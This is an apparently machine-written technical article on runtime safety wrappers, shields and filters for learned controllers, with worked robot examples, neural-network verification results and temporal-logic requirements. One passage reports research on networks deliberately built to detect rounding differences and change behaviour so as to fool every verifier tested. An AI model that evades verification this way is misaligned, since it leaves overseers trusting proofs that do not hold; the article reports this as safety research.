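# Runtime safety wrappers for learned components in autonomous systems

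## Why learned components need protection at run time

A runtime safety wrapper is a small mechanism between a learned component and the machine it controls. It checks each output before the machine acts on it and blocks, corrects or replaces any that would lead to harm. Engineers have fitted such mechanisms to road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms. Neural networks have made them more attractive, because nobody can tell from a large network's weights what it will do in every situation.

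A *learned component* is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Musau (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, uses the name "learning-enabled component" for any part that engineers build with machine learning or other data-driven methods. Examples include a network that turns a distance and a speed into a braking command and a network that finds pedestrians in a camera image. *Design-time analysis* is the verification, simulation and testing that engineers do before they deploy the system. A *wrapper* operates after deployment, on one decision at a time. Engineers still need the wrapper after design-time analysis, partly because the mathematics is hard and partly because the world differs from the model.

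### The control loop

An ordinary controller runs in a loop. Sensors measure the *state*, the numbers that describe the machine at a given moment, such as its position and speed. The controller turns the state into a command, the machine carries it out, the state changes, and the loop starts again. With a wrapper, the command that the learned controller requests can differ from the one that the machine receives.

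```
Without a wrapper

  state --> learned controller --> command --> machine --> new state

With a wrapper

  state --> learned controller --> requested command --> wrapper --> corrected command --> machine
    |                                                       ^
    +-------------------------------------------------------+
```

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial from aerospace control, says the wrapper must keep the system safe and, subject to that, keep the corrected command as close as possible to the requested one. Most of the time the two commands are identical.

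The wrapper needs the state and the requested command, but no information about how the controller chose that command. A proof about the wrapper therefore holds for any controller inside it, so the proof gets no harder as the controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it after every update. The controller can even be a person. Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16 fighters out of dives, is a wrapper around a pilot. Hobbs and colleagues caution that they intend the wrapper to raise confidence in a system whose controller already deserves some trust, not to justify using an untrustworthy controller.

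### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall and driving straight towards it at v metres per second. The command is an acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s², where −1 means full braking. The safety requirement is that d never falls below zero, so a robot that stops just touching the wall still passes.

If the robot brakes at 1 m/s² from speed v, it stops in v seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/2 metres. That is 2 m from a speed of 2 m/s and 8 m from 4 m/s.

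The *constraint set* contains every state that currently meets the requirement, which here means every state with d ≥ 0. The *safe set* is the smaller set of states from which some allowed control can keep the system in the constraint set for ever. For a robot moving towards the wall, that means d ≥ v²/2. (Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" more loosely and call this largest version the viability kernel.) A robot 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s is in the constraint set but outside the safe set, because even under full braking it will hit the wall at about 2.4 m/s. A wrapper that checked only the constraint set would not react until the robot hit the wall.

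The safe set is useful because it can be made *invariant*. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if the system, once inside, never leaves. The robot's margin is m = d − v²/2. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at the commanded rate a, so the margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a). Under full braking that rate is zero, so the robot keeps its margin until it stops. If it coasts, it loses v metres of margin per second, and at full acceleration it loses twice that. The wrapper can therefore let any request through while m is above zero. When m reaches zero, full braking is the only command that keeps the robot in the safe set. A wrapper that follows this rule exactly makes the safe set invariant, whatever the learned controller requests.

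No such rule exists for the constraint set, because the robot's brakes have limited strength. Whether a set is invariant depends on both the machine and how it is controlled. With brakes twice as strong, the same robot moving at 4 m/s would need only 4 m to stop.

### What neural-network verification asks

One could instead try to prove that the network itself always brakes in time. Neural-network verification checks whether any input that meets a stated precondition makes the network produce a forbidden output. For the robot, the precondition might be a distance between 8 and 8.1 m and a speed between 3.9 and 4 m/s, and the forbidden output might be any command above zero, which would speed the robot up. A verifier either finds such an input, called a *counterexample*, or proves that none exists. Testing tries only finitely many inputs, and some trained policies that never crashed in tests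 later failed verification.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of neural networks ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. They worked on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 internal nodes and maps readings about two aircraft to advice on whether to turn. They proved, for instance, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

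ReLU networks are hard to verify because each node has two cases. A node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero if it is negative. Once you fix which case holds at every node, the network reduces to a linear function and verification becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But n nodes allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which for 300 nodes is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most of these without checking them individually, but they are not guaranteed to do so every time because the problem is NP-complete.

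A problem is in NP if a short hint is enough to check a "yes" answer quickly. Katz and colleagues used the offending input as the hint. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, noticed that this argument did not show that some offending input always has a short description. They instead used the list of cases, one per node, as the hint and checked the rest with a linear program.

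NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that every other problem in NP can be translated into them. The proof that verifying networks is NP-complete starts from 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a formula made of three-part "or" clauses. A network can compute such a clause as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which, for inputs of 0 or 1, equals 1 if at least one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is true, and extra nodes force the inputs to behave like truth values. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3SAT formula quickly, which no known method can do. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

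A worst-case result need not describe the typical case, and verification has improved a great deal in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the 116 seconds allowed for each. Some of these questions originally took days or never finished. The best tool also proved all 18 properties set for an image network with 138 million parameters, although each property concerned changes to the pixels of a single image. The best tool solved 63.3% of a harder set of 60 questions about image classifiers, but the proposer had deliberately included questions on which a leading verifier had already run out of time. That verifier had run out of time on only about 5% of the 60,000 questions in the original pool.

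### What the answers leave undone

Of the 186 ACAS Xu questions, 139 ended in a proof and 47 in a counterexample. Each counterexample is a set of five input values for which the network gives advice that the property forbids. It shows that the network is unsafe at that point, but not which advice would be right or how far the faulty region extends. Retraining may remove the fault, but it also changes the weights that produce every other output, so the earlier proofs no longer apply.

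For the robot, the missing answer is simply to brake. That answer comes from the stopping distance, which depends on the robot and its brakes, and it is not in the verifier's output. A wrapper has to include it because the machine must receive some command when danger arises.

A proof can also fall short. Suppose a verifier shows that the network never accelerates in the small region described above. The robot might still coast at 8 m and 4 m/s, where coasting makes a collision just as certain. Safety depends on what a whole sequence of outputs does to the machine, which a proof about single outputs doesn't cover. Engineers can close part of this gap by building a model of the machine's motion into the network and verifying the combination. One set in the 2026 competition does this for control tasks with two to six state variables, and includes checks of whether a learned safe region is invariant.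 Three tools settled all 12 instances. These results are evidence about closed loops, but only for small systems and on the assumption that the motion model is right.

Verifiers can themselves be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition returned at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. Even a correct proof about a network in exact arithmetic need not hold for the deployed program, which rounds numbers, with results that depend on the order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect these differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and the networks fooled every verifier tested. This shows that such a proof can fail for the deployed program, but because the networks were designed to deceive, it does not show that ordinary proofs often fail.

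Learned components also meet conditions that nobody modelled. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that design-time work always leaves a gap, because environments are open, inputs differ from the training data, perception is uncertain and models are incomplete. A wrapper narrows this gap by comparing the present state with the safe set on every cycle. If the measured state is right, the wrapper stops a dangerous request whatever caused it, including causes that no test covered.

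A wrapper does not remove the gap, because it relies on a model too. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 16 m to stop from 4 m/s. A wrapper that still uses 1 m/s² will wait until the wall is 8 m away, brake as hard as it can, and hit the wall at about 2.8 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model. Someone therefore has to establish the braking figure before deployment, and a monitor has to detect when it stops being true during operation.

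### From Simplex to robots driven by foundation models

The idea is older than deep learning. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and whose best-known account appeared in 2001, pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can, and switches to the simple one when the capable one risks putting the system in an unsafe state. *Shield Synthesis* (2015), by Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, came from hardware design. It automatically generates a component, called a shield, from a few critical properties and attaches it to a design too complex to verify. In its example, a traffic-light controller may contain complex code for sensors and traffic flow, while the shield enforces little more than the rule that two crossing roads never both have green. Work of this kind often states its rules in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements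 about what must happen, or never happen, over time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, usually cited as 2018) applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every experiment, but shielding required an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

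Much current work concerns robots driven by foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and use for many tasks. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes an accident in which the robot reaches for a dish, as instructed, and its forearm knocks over a glass. Zheng and colleagues consider direct verification of such models impractical because the models are so large and correct behaviour is hard to specify. A wrapper can work without changing the model's weights, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates whether one wrapper could take its safety rules in ordinary language. It is less clear how wrappers affect the robot's performance on its tasks. In *VLPSA* (2026), a wrapper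 improved collision avoidance in all cases but helped with some tasks and hindered others. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, trace such losses to the wrapper's corrections, which can push the robot into positions that its training data hardly covered, where the model's next commands become unreliable. They added training demonstrations that complete the same task by different routes, and the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 0% for the ordinary models to as much as 90%.

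## Choosing the type of wrapper and stating what it must prevent

In the example of the robot and the wall, one rule was enough because there was one hazard, one command and an exact measurement of distance. On a real machine, engineers have to decide where in the control loop the wrapper acts and what it must prevent. Each decision limits the other, because a wrapper can only enforce requirements about things it can measure, and only through the commands it can change.

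### Where the wrapper acts

Suppose the robot is 4 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. Its controller now issues one command per second, and the motor holds each command until the next. Without a wrapper, the learned controller would accelerate at 1 m/s² for the next second. The robot would then be 1.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s, and it would need 4.5 m to stop. If it coasts instead, it will be 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, which is just enough distance to stop.

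A *pre-shield* gives the controller a list of safe actions, here braking and coasting, before the controller picks one. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a pre-shield is simple to add when the learning algorithm has a "masked" version, which takes a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Several popular algorithms have one. Without it, a pre-shield can be hard to add.

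A *post-shield* lets the controller choose an action, such as accelerating, and replaces it if it is unsafe. It works with any controller, but the designer has to pick the replacement. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the learned policy rates highest. Replacement can also distort training if the robot coasts but the algorithm credits the resulting reward to accelerating, so Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the action that the shield chose. Waiting until the last moment to intervene can also make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

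A *filter* works on a continuous command. In this state every acceleration from −1 to 0 is safe, so a filter would change a request for +1 to 0 and leave a request for −0.3 alone. It typically finds the nearest safe command by solving a small optimisation problem on each cycle, using derivatives of the motion model, so the corrections vary smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues describe a good use for one at the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders run their own code on a swarm of small robots. The operators cannot verify every visitor's program but want each experiment to stay close to what the visitor wrote, so a filter changes the commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions.

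A *switch* hands the robot to a fallback controller, which brakes fully and stops it 2 m from the wall. The switching logic can be very simple, and engineers can test the fallback thoroughly in advance. Auto GCAS is a switch whose fallback always rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. However, switches act abruptly, and rapid switching back and forth, known as chatter, wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant.

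A *guard* checks perception readings instead of commands. If the distance sensor read 6 m a second ago and now reads 40 m, the guard rejects the new reading, because the robot cannot have moved that far in a second. The other four wrappers would have let the robot accelerate if they had used the 40 m reading. But a guard does not determine what the robot does without a reading, so it must be combined with one of the other wrappers.

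| Type | What it needs to know | Disturbance to the task | Computing cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-shield | The safe actions in every state | Low, since the controller picks its favourite safe action | High before deployment, then a table lookup | The menu is empty |
| Post-shield | Whether the chosen action is safe, and a safe replacement | Depends on the replacement | Much the same as a pre-shield | Oscillation at the edge of the safe set |
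| Filter | A continuous motion model and a safe set | Usually low | An optimisation problem on every cycle | No command satisfies every constraint |
| Switch | The states from which the fallback works | High while the fallback is in control | Low with a stored region, higher with simulation | Chatter, or switching too late |
| Guard | What a believable reading looks like | None until it rejects a reading | Usually low | It accepts a believable but wrong reading |

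The existing system often determines the type of wrapper. A finished controller that cannot choose from a list of allowed actions rules out a pre-shield. If the machine's only trusted manoeuvre is an emergency stop, the main option left is a switch that triggers it.

### Checking in advance or looking ahead

The robot's safe set is defined by the formula d ≥ v²/2, which engineers can derive in advance and the wrapper can evaluate almost instantly. For a machine with many state variables, computing the safe set may be intractable, or the methods that finish may return a set much smaller than the true one.

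The alternative is to look ahead during operation. On each cycle, the wrapper simulates the fallback from the current state and checks that the path never breaks the safety requirement and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain indefinitely. If the robot is 8.5 m from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, the simulated braking lasts four seconds and leaves the robot stationary half a metre from the wall. Because the robot can stay there indefinitely, simulating those four seconds is enough to show that the fallback keeps it safe from then on. Aeroplanes cannot stop in the air, so their simulations end in a safe circling pattern.

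Looking ahead also makes it easier to adapt to changing conditions. If the floor is wet, the wrapper can use the lower braking figure in its simulation, whereas a stored safe set would need recomputing. But prediction errors grow with the length of the simulation, and a simulation that checks only certain instants can miss a violation between them. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the two methods combine well, because computing a larger safe region in advance shortens the simulation needed to reach it.

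With a switch, designers must also decide when the learned controller gets control back. An *unlatched* fallback returns it as soon as the danger condition clears. The robot might then brake for a second, accelerate for a second and brake again. A *latched* fallback prevents this alternation by keeping control until a separate release condition is met, such as the robot coming to a stop or a person approving a restart, but the interruption lasts longer. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft's course is clear of the ground.

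### When a wrapper does not help

A wrapper can keep a robot safe only if a safe action is available. When the robot is 5 m from the wall and approaching at 4 m/s, it will hit the wall whatever the wrapper commands. Könighofer and colleagues note that nobody can compute a shield where no safe action exists, and that the practical remedy is to relax the safety requirement, if that is acceptable. Engineers can also restrict the robot so that it never enters such a state. For example, if its sensor detects walls only within 5 m, a speed limit of 3.1 m/s ensures that it can stop before hitting any wall it detects.

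The wrapper must also detect the hazard. The beams of many laser range sensors pass through glass, so a robot driving towards a glass door may measure the distance to the wall behind the door. No rule about that distance will prevent the collision. The robot needs another sensor that can detect glass, or it has to be restricted to buildings without glass doors.

An intervention can itself be dangerous. Auto GCAS, for example, must not pull up during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To decide when it could intervene, researchers had pilots fly towards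 the ground and recover when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, they decided that an intervention within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment does not count as a nuisance.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a wrapper if a simple controller can do the job or if engineers can exhaustively verify the complex controller. A wrapper adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers.

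### From a hazard to a requirement

A wrapper cannot evaluate an instruction like "do not hit people", so the requirement has to be written as a constraint on measurable quantities. Let p be the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person, and let v be the robot's speed. The robot cannot guarantee that p is always at least 0.5, because a person can walk up to it while it is standing still. But it can stand still whenever someone is closer than that, so the requirement becomes p ≥ 0.5 or v = 0.

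In linear temporal logic (LTL), the same requirement is G(near → stopped). G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and *near* and *stopped* are statements that are true or false at each moment. Two other common operators are F, "eventually", and U, "until". Temporal logic is most useful when a requirement depends on the order of events. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses such a requirement from an engine controller: after the engine leaves its high-power mode, the relative error in its air-fuel ratio must stay below 0.02 until the engine returns to that mode. To check this, a wrapper needs both the error and a record that the engine has left high-power mode.

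The robot cannot stop instantly, so it must begin braking well before anyone is within 0.5 m. The distance at which it must begin depends on assumptions about the robot, its sensor and the person. The table gives one set of assumptions for a robot moving at 2 m/s and a person walking towards each other.

| Assumption | Value | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that must remain when the robot stops | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
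| Braking | At least 1 m/s² | 2.0 m |
| Speed of the approaching person | At most 1.5 m/s | 3.0 m |
| Delay between measuring and braking, during which the robot coasts | At most 0.2 s | 0.7 m |
| Error in the measured distance | At most 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| **Total** | | **6.3 m** |

The guarantee can fail if the value in any row is wrong. If the person runs at 3 m/s, the robot needs 9.6 m. Engineers should therefore write these values down next to the requirement, along with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which they expect the values to hold. Zheng and colleagues would also record what passes between components, including units, coordinate systems, how long a reading stays valid and what a perception component reports when it is uncertain. They want the component to be able to report "unknown", because if it can only report "person" or "no person", the wrapper cannot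 distinguish an empty corridor from a dirty lens.

When a hazard cannot be ruled out completely, the requirement needs a time limit and an acceptable probability. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, for example, a user can request the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps and have the shield classify any action whose risk exceeds 5% as unsafe. The time limit matters because, as Könighofer and colleagues explain, an event with even a tiny fixed chance at every step will almost certainly happen eventually. The 5% threshold is a decision about acceptable risk and cannot be derived from the model.

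### Keeping only what matters for safety

The learned controller may use camera images, battery level and goal location, but the wrapper needs only d and v to protect the robot from the wall. A model that keeps only the features relevant to safety is called an *abstraction*, and whether engineers can compute a shield often depends on it. Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle billions of states, but ten quantities with ten possible values each make ten billion. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, they suggest leaving out the temperature and the destination.

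A shield cannot protect against a danger that its model omits, so designers who leave a feature out of the model are assuming that it doesn't affect safety. If cold weather weakened a drone's motors, for example, the model would need to include temperature.

The wrapper also needs a function that maps each observation to a state of the abstraction. Small choices in this function can undo the guarantee. Suppose the abstraction stores distance in steps of 0.5 m and speed in steps of 0.5 m/s, and the function rounds to the nearest step. A robot 7.8 m from the wall at 4.1 m/s is then treated as being 8 m away at 4 m/s, where it has just enough room to stop. The robot actually needs 8.4 m to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 1.1 m/s even if it brakes at once.

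Rounding distance down and speed up avoids this error. The function then returns 7.5 m and 4.5 m/s, which the wrapper correctly treats as unsafe. However, this rounding sometimes makes the wrapper intervene too early. At 8.4 m and 3.6 m/s, the robot has almost 2 m to spare, but the rounded state has none. Smaller rounding steps reduce early interventions but enlarge the model.

Pranger and Könighofer avoid the mapping problem in their grid-world test environments by generating the safety model from the same definition as the environment, so the two match. No such definition exists for a physical robot's environment. If a neural network estimates d from a camera image, the mapping is itself a learned component, and any error in its estimate enters the safety check directly.

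### Requirements that cannot all hold

Now suppose the robot carries a stack of boxes that will fall if it brakes harder than 0.5 m/s². It must avoid hitting the wall and keep the boxes from falling, and each requirement is easy to meet alone. Full braking prevents a collision from any state with d ≥ v²/2, and coasting never disturbs the boxes.

Together, the two rules can leave the robot with no acceptable command. At 8 m from the wall and 4 m/s, avoiding the wall requires braking at 1 m/s², but protecting the boxes limits braking to 0.5 m/s². At 10 m and the same speed, the robot can still brake at 0.5 m/s² without breaking either rule, but after 4 m it will be 6 m from the wall at about 3.5 m/s, where no command satisfies both. The wrapper must therefore check both that a command is acceptable now and that it leads to a state in which another acceptable command exists.

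A set of requirements is *realisable* if, in every permitted state, some action satisfies all of them and leads to another permitted state. Engineers can make the loaded robot's requirements realisable by permitting only states with d ≥ v², where v² is the stopping distance under gentle braking. At 4 m/s, the robot must then start braking 16 m from the wall instead of 8 m. They could also accept that boxes may fall in an emergency and let the wall rule override the other rule. People have to decide which requirement to relax, even if a solver finds the conflict.

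*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that a system in an uncertain environment that has obeyed the shield so far always have some way to continue obeying it, whatever the environment does next. The paper proves that a shield has this property if it always allows at least one action.

When no action meets the risk threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield offers the least risky actions instead. This is sensible in those states, and it means the program always has an action to take. But it can easily hide the fact that the threshold no longer holds, so engineers still need to know whether the machine can reach those states.

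Logical abstraction can introduce impossible commands too. In Wu and colleagues' engine example, one requirement depends on whether the error is below 0.2 and another on whether it is below 0.02. Earlier methods treated these as two unrelated true-or-false signals. If the controller's error failed both tests when only the stricter one mattered, the shield corrected only that one, and so required an error that was below 0.02 but not below 0.2. Wu and colleagues rule out such combinations while computing the shield, because there may be no time to search for another answer during operation.

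*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of check to robots with continuous states and actions, where nobody can list every case. For a navigating robot, the paper translates "do not collide" into thresholds on the robot's lidar readings, which measure distance in many directions. Requirements can also depend on the past, such as a rule against going round in loops. Before deployment, the method checks that the shield has a safe action to choose in every state.

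A realisable shield can always find an action that satisfies its formulas, but the formulas cover only what the sensors report. Testing cannot replace the check for realisability, because a test visits only the states that a particular policy reaches. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues improved safety without reducing the policy's success rate.

### Language models as drafters of requirements

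Few engineers can write temporal logic fluently, and most safety requirements start as ordinary prose. Zheng and colleagues propose that language models draft the formal versions, extract requirements from documents and point out missing assumptions. Something other than the model must then check every draft. In TARGET, one system they describe, a model translates traffic rules into a small restricted language, and conventional software validates the result and builds driving tests from it.

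Evidence on the quality of drafts is mixed. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), Newcomb and Ochoa gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six general-purpose models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. They conclude that such models are becoming viable "front-end assistants" for engineers. However, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that leading models write grammatical formulas more than 90% of the time, but that the formulas often fail to express the intended property.

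Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, measured a similar gap for their translation system on more than 200,000 requirements. Software confirmed that 86% of its formulas were satisfiable, meaning that at least one possible behaviour obeys each one, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. The 28% figure probably understates the system's usefulness, because an ambiguous sentence can have several defensible translations and Quansah and Bonnah compared each draft with a reference. Newcomb and Ochoa used their reference formulas only as guides for this reason. Still, the gap shows that satisfiability is weak evidence of a correct translation.

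Given the instruction "the robot must stop when a person is near", a model might draft G(near → F stopped), which means that whenever a person is near, the robot eventually stops. The formula is grammatical and satisfiable, but it allows the robot to run the person over and stop a minute later. A shield built from it would provably enforce the formula and still allow this collision.

A realisability check would not catch the mistake, and could even reject the correct formula while passing the faulty draft. This happens if the model of the environment allows a person to appear right beside a moving robot, which makes the correct formula, G(near → stopped), unrealisable. An engineer who kept rewriting formulas until one passed could easily end up with the faulty version. The right response is to add the missing assumptions about walking speed and sensing.

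Newcomb and Ochoa asked each model to explain its formula in plain language, which helps readers who don't know the notation. But because the same model writes the explanation, it can repeat the misreading. Zheng and colleagues call for checks of syntax, types and satisfiability, a link from each formula back to its source requirement, and a comparison with how the system behaves. For the robot, that comparison could use a handful of recordings that a person has labelled acceptable or unacceptable. One should show the robot hitting someone and then stopping, because the faulty draft accepts that recording. Better language models will make fewer such errors, but where the original sentence is ambiguous, someone responsible for the robot still has to say what was intended.

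## Computing a shield for a system with finitely many states

If a requirement is precise and the machine's model has finitely many states, a computer can produce the shield without anyone deriving a formula like d ≥ v²/2. The standard method treats the problem as a *safety game* between the controller and its environment. The controller chooses actions and has to avoid the unsafe states. The environment chooses everything else, such as whether a wheel slips, and tries to force the system into an unsafe state. A controller that wins against this worst-case opponent also keeps the system safe in an ordinary environment, where wheels slip only by chance.

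### Solving the safety game

The algorithm works by elimination.

1. Start with the set of all states that are not unsafe.
2. Delete every state in which no action is certain to keep the system inside the set, whatever the environment does.
3. If step 2 deleted anything, repeat it, because other states may have depended on the deleted ones.
4. Stop when a whole pass deletes nothing.

The states that remain form the *winning region*, the finite counterpart of the safe set. In each of these states, the shield permits exactly the actions whose possible outcomes are all in the winning region. The algorithm always stops, since each pass except the last removes at least one state. According to Bloem and colleagues, solving such a game takes time proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions.

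Every remaining state has at least one permitted action, and that action leads to another remaining state, so the shield never runs out of actions. The deletions are also unavoidable, because the environment can force a violation in one step from a state deleted in the first pass, and within two steps from a state deleted in the second. The shield therefore blocks no action that it could safely permit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* proves a version of this for learning systems, in which every blocked action has a nonzero chance of leading to a violation in some environment that fits the model, however the learner behaves afterwards. If the algorithm deletes the system's starting state, the requirement is not realisable.

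Suppose the robot's distance d from the wall is now a whole number of cells from 0 to 10 and its speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step, which gives 11 × 4 = 44 states. In each step, the controller changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and then the distance falls by the new speed. The distance must not fall below 0.

The first pass deletes three of them. Even if it brakes, a robot at speed 2 moves at least one more cell, so it hits the wall from 0 cells away. A robot at speed 3 moves at least two, so it hits the wall from 0 or 1 cells away. The second pass deletes the state with d = 2 and v = 3, because braking there takes the robot to d = 0 at speed 2, where it can no longer avoid the wall. The third pass deletes nothing, so 40 states remain.

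The surviving states are those with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, so d must be at least 0, 1 and 3 cells at speeds 1, 2 and 3. The bound is the distance the robot covers while braking, (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0. It is shorter than v²/2 because this simplified robot changes speed before it moves. Engineers could not use the result for the continuous robot, which needs 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s.

Now suppose a slippery floor can add one cell to any move, but a stationary robot does not slip. The environment controls when the robot slips. The same algorithm then deletes seven states, and the limits become 0, 2 and 5 cells. The table shows what the shield does when the robot is 4 cells from the wall at speed 2.

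| Action | Dry floor | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Brake to speed 1 | 3 cells left, 0 needed: permitted | 2 or 3 cells left, 0 needed: permitted |
| Stay at speed 2 | 2 cells left, 1 needed: permitted | 1 or 2 cells left, 2 needed: blocked |
| Accelerate to speed 3 | 1 cell left, 3 needed: blocked | 0 or 1 cells left, 5 needed: blocked |

### The first shields, for digital circuits

Bloem and colleagues used safety games in 2015 to protect digital circuits, which raised a problem that the robot does not have. A circuit does not detect that the shield has changed its output. Its internal state updates as if the original output had gone through, so that state can stop matching the output the shield sent.

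In their traffic-light example, a highway crosses a farm road and the shield enforces three rules: the two roads never both have green, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment when both are red. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller wrongly gives green to both. The shield could leave only the farm road green or turn both lights red. If it leaves the farm road green and the controller's next output is green for the highway only, the shield must intervene again, because the third rule forbids switching directly. If it turns both lights red, it can pass that next output through unchanged.

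A shield is *k-stabilising* if, after each violation, its output differs from the controller's for at most k steps in a row. To achieve this, the shield lists the states that the controller may have been meant to reach and removes those that further outputs rule out. The synthesis program tries k = 1 first and then larger values. If the controller makes a second mistake during the recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits how long it deviates.

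Bloem and colleagues planted two bugs in a traffic-light controller. At one rare moment, the controller switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway, and when an emergency vehicle approached, it turned only the highway light red. In their test, the shield corrected each bug by changing the output for a single step. They also tested an arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared data bus. A planted counting error made it start a transfer too early, and the shield blocked the transfer. The arbiter then waited for the end of a transfer that had never begun, and its output matched the shield's again only after that wait.

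Computing a bus-arbiter shield took 0.1 seconds for one rule and 242 seconds for a set of rules whose combined specification had 18 states. For three other sets, the computation did not finish within an hour. Computation time grows mainly because of the list of intended states, since n states have 2ⁿ possible subsets. Bloem and colleagues did not expect this to matter much in practice, since the critical rules of a system are usually few and simple.

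For some requirements, no finite k exists, because an unlucky sequence of outputs could keep the shield deviating for ever. An *admissible* shield can still be used in this case. Where a limit on the recovery time exists, it achieves the shortest one. Elsewhere, it picks the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the controller's later outputs happen to be favourable. In later tests on the bus arbiter, three of nine sets of rules had an admissible shield but no k-stabilising one. The same line of research also produced a shield that disabled unsafe waypoints on a human drone operator's screen and displayed the reasons.

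### Shields for learning systems

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* applied the method to programs that learn by trial and error. After each correction, the learner observes the resulting state and chooses its next action from there, so the shield needs only the winning region and does not have to track the actions the learner originally chose.

The paper's worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must wait at least three seconds between switches to limit wear. The learner has to find out how to save energy, because nobody has modelled how the energy used for heating depends on the water level.

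Whether the valve may move depends partly on how long it has been in its position, so the algorithm combines this time with the water level in each state. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield computed from it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening the valve commits the system to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if no water leaves, so a tank holding 94 litres could reach its limit. When the level is low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. The algorithm derives these thresholds from the rules and the flow rates.

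The proof covers the tank only for as long as the model is right. If the real tank does something the model excludes, such as filling at 3 litres per second, the game counts as won for the controller from that moment, whatever happens next. This convention is sensible because no controller can defend against an environment that may do anything.

The shield has to stay in place after training, because the learned policy may still choose unsafe actions.

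### When the danger is a matter of chance

A safety game treats a one-in-a-million slip the same as one that happens every time. If every action carries some tiny risk, the algorithm deletes every state and no shield exists. Even when a shield exists, it may block most actions, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. MDPs are Markov decision processes, models in which each action can lead to several next states with known probabilities.

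A *probabilistic shield* uses these probabilities to give every action in every state a risk:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′, h − 1)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. p(s′, h − 1) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ within the remaining h − 1 steps if the controller acts as safely as possible. It equals 1 if s′ is unsafe. The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold.

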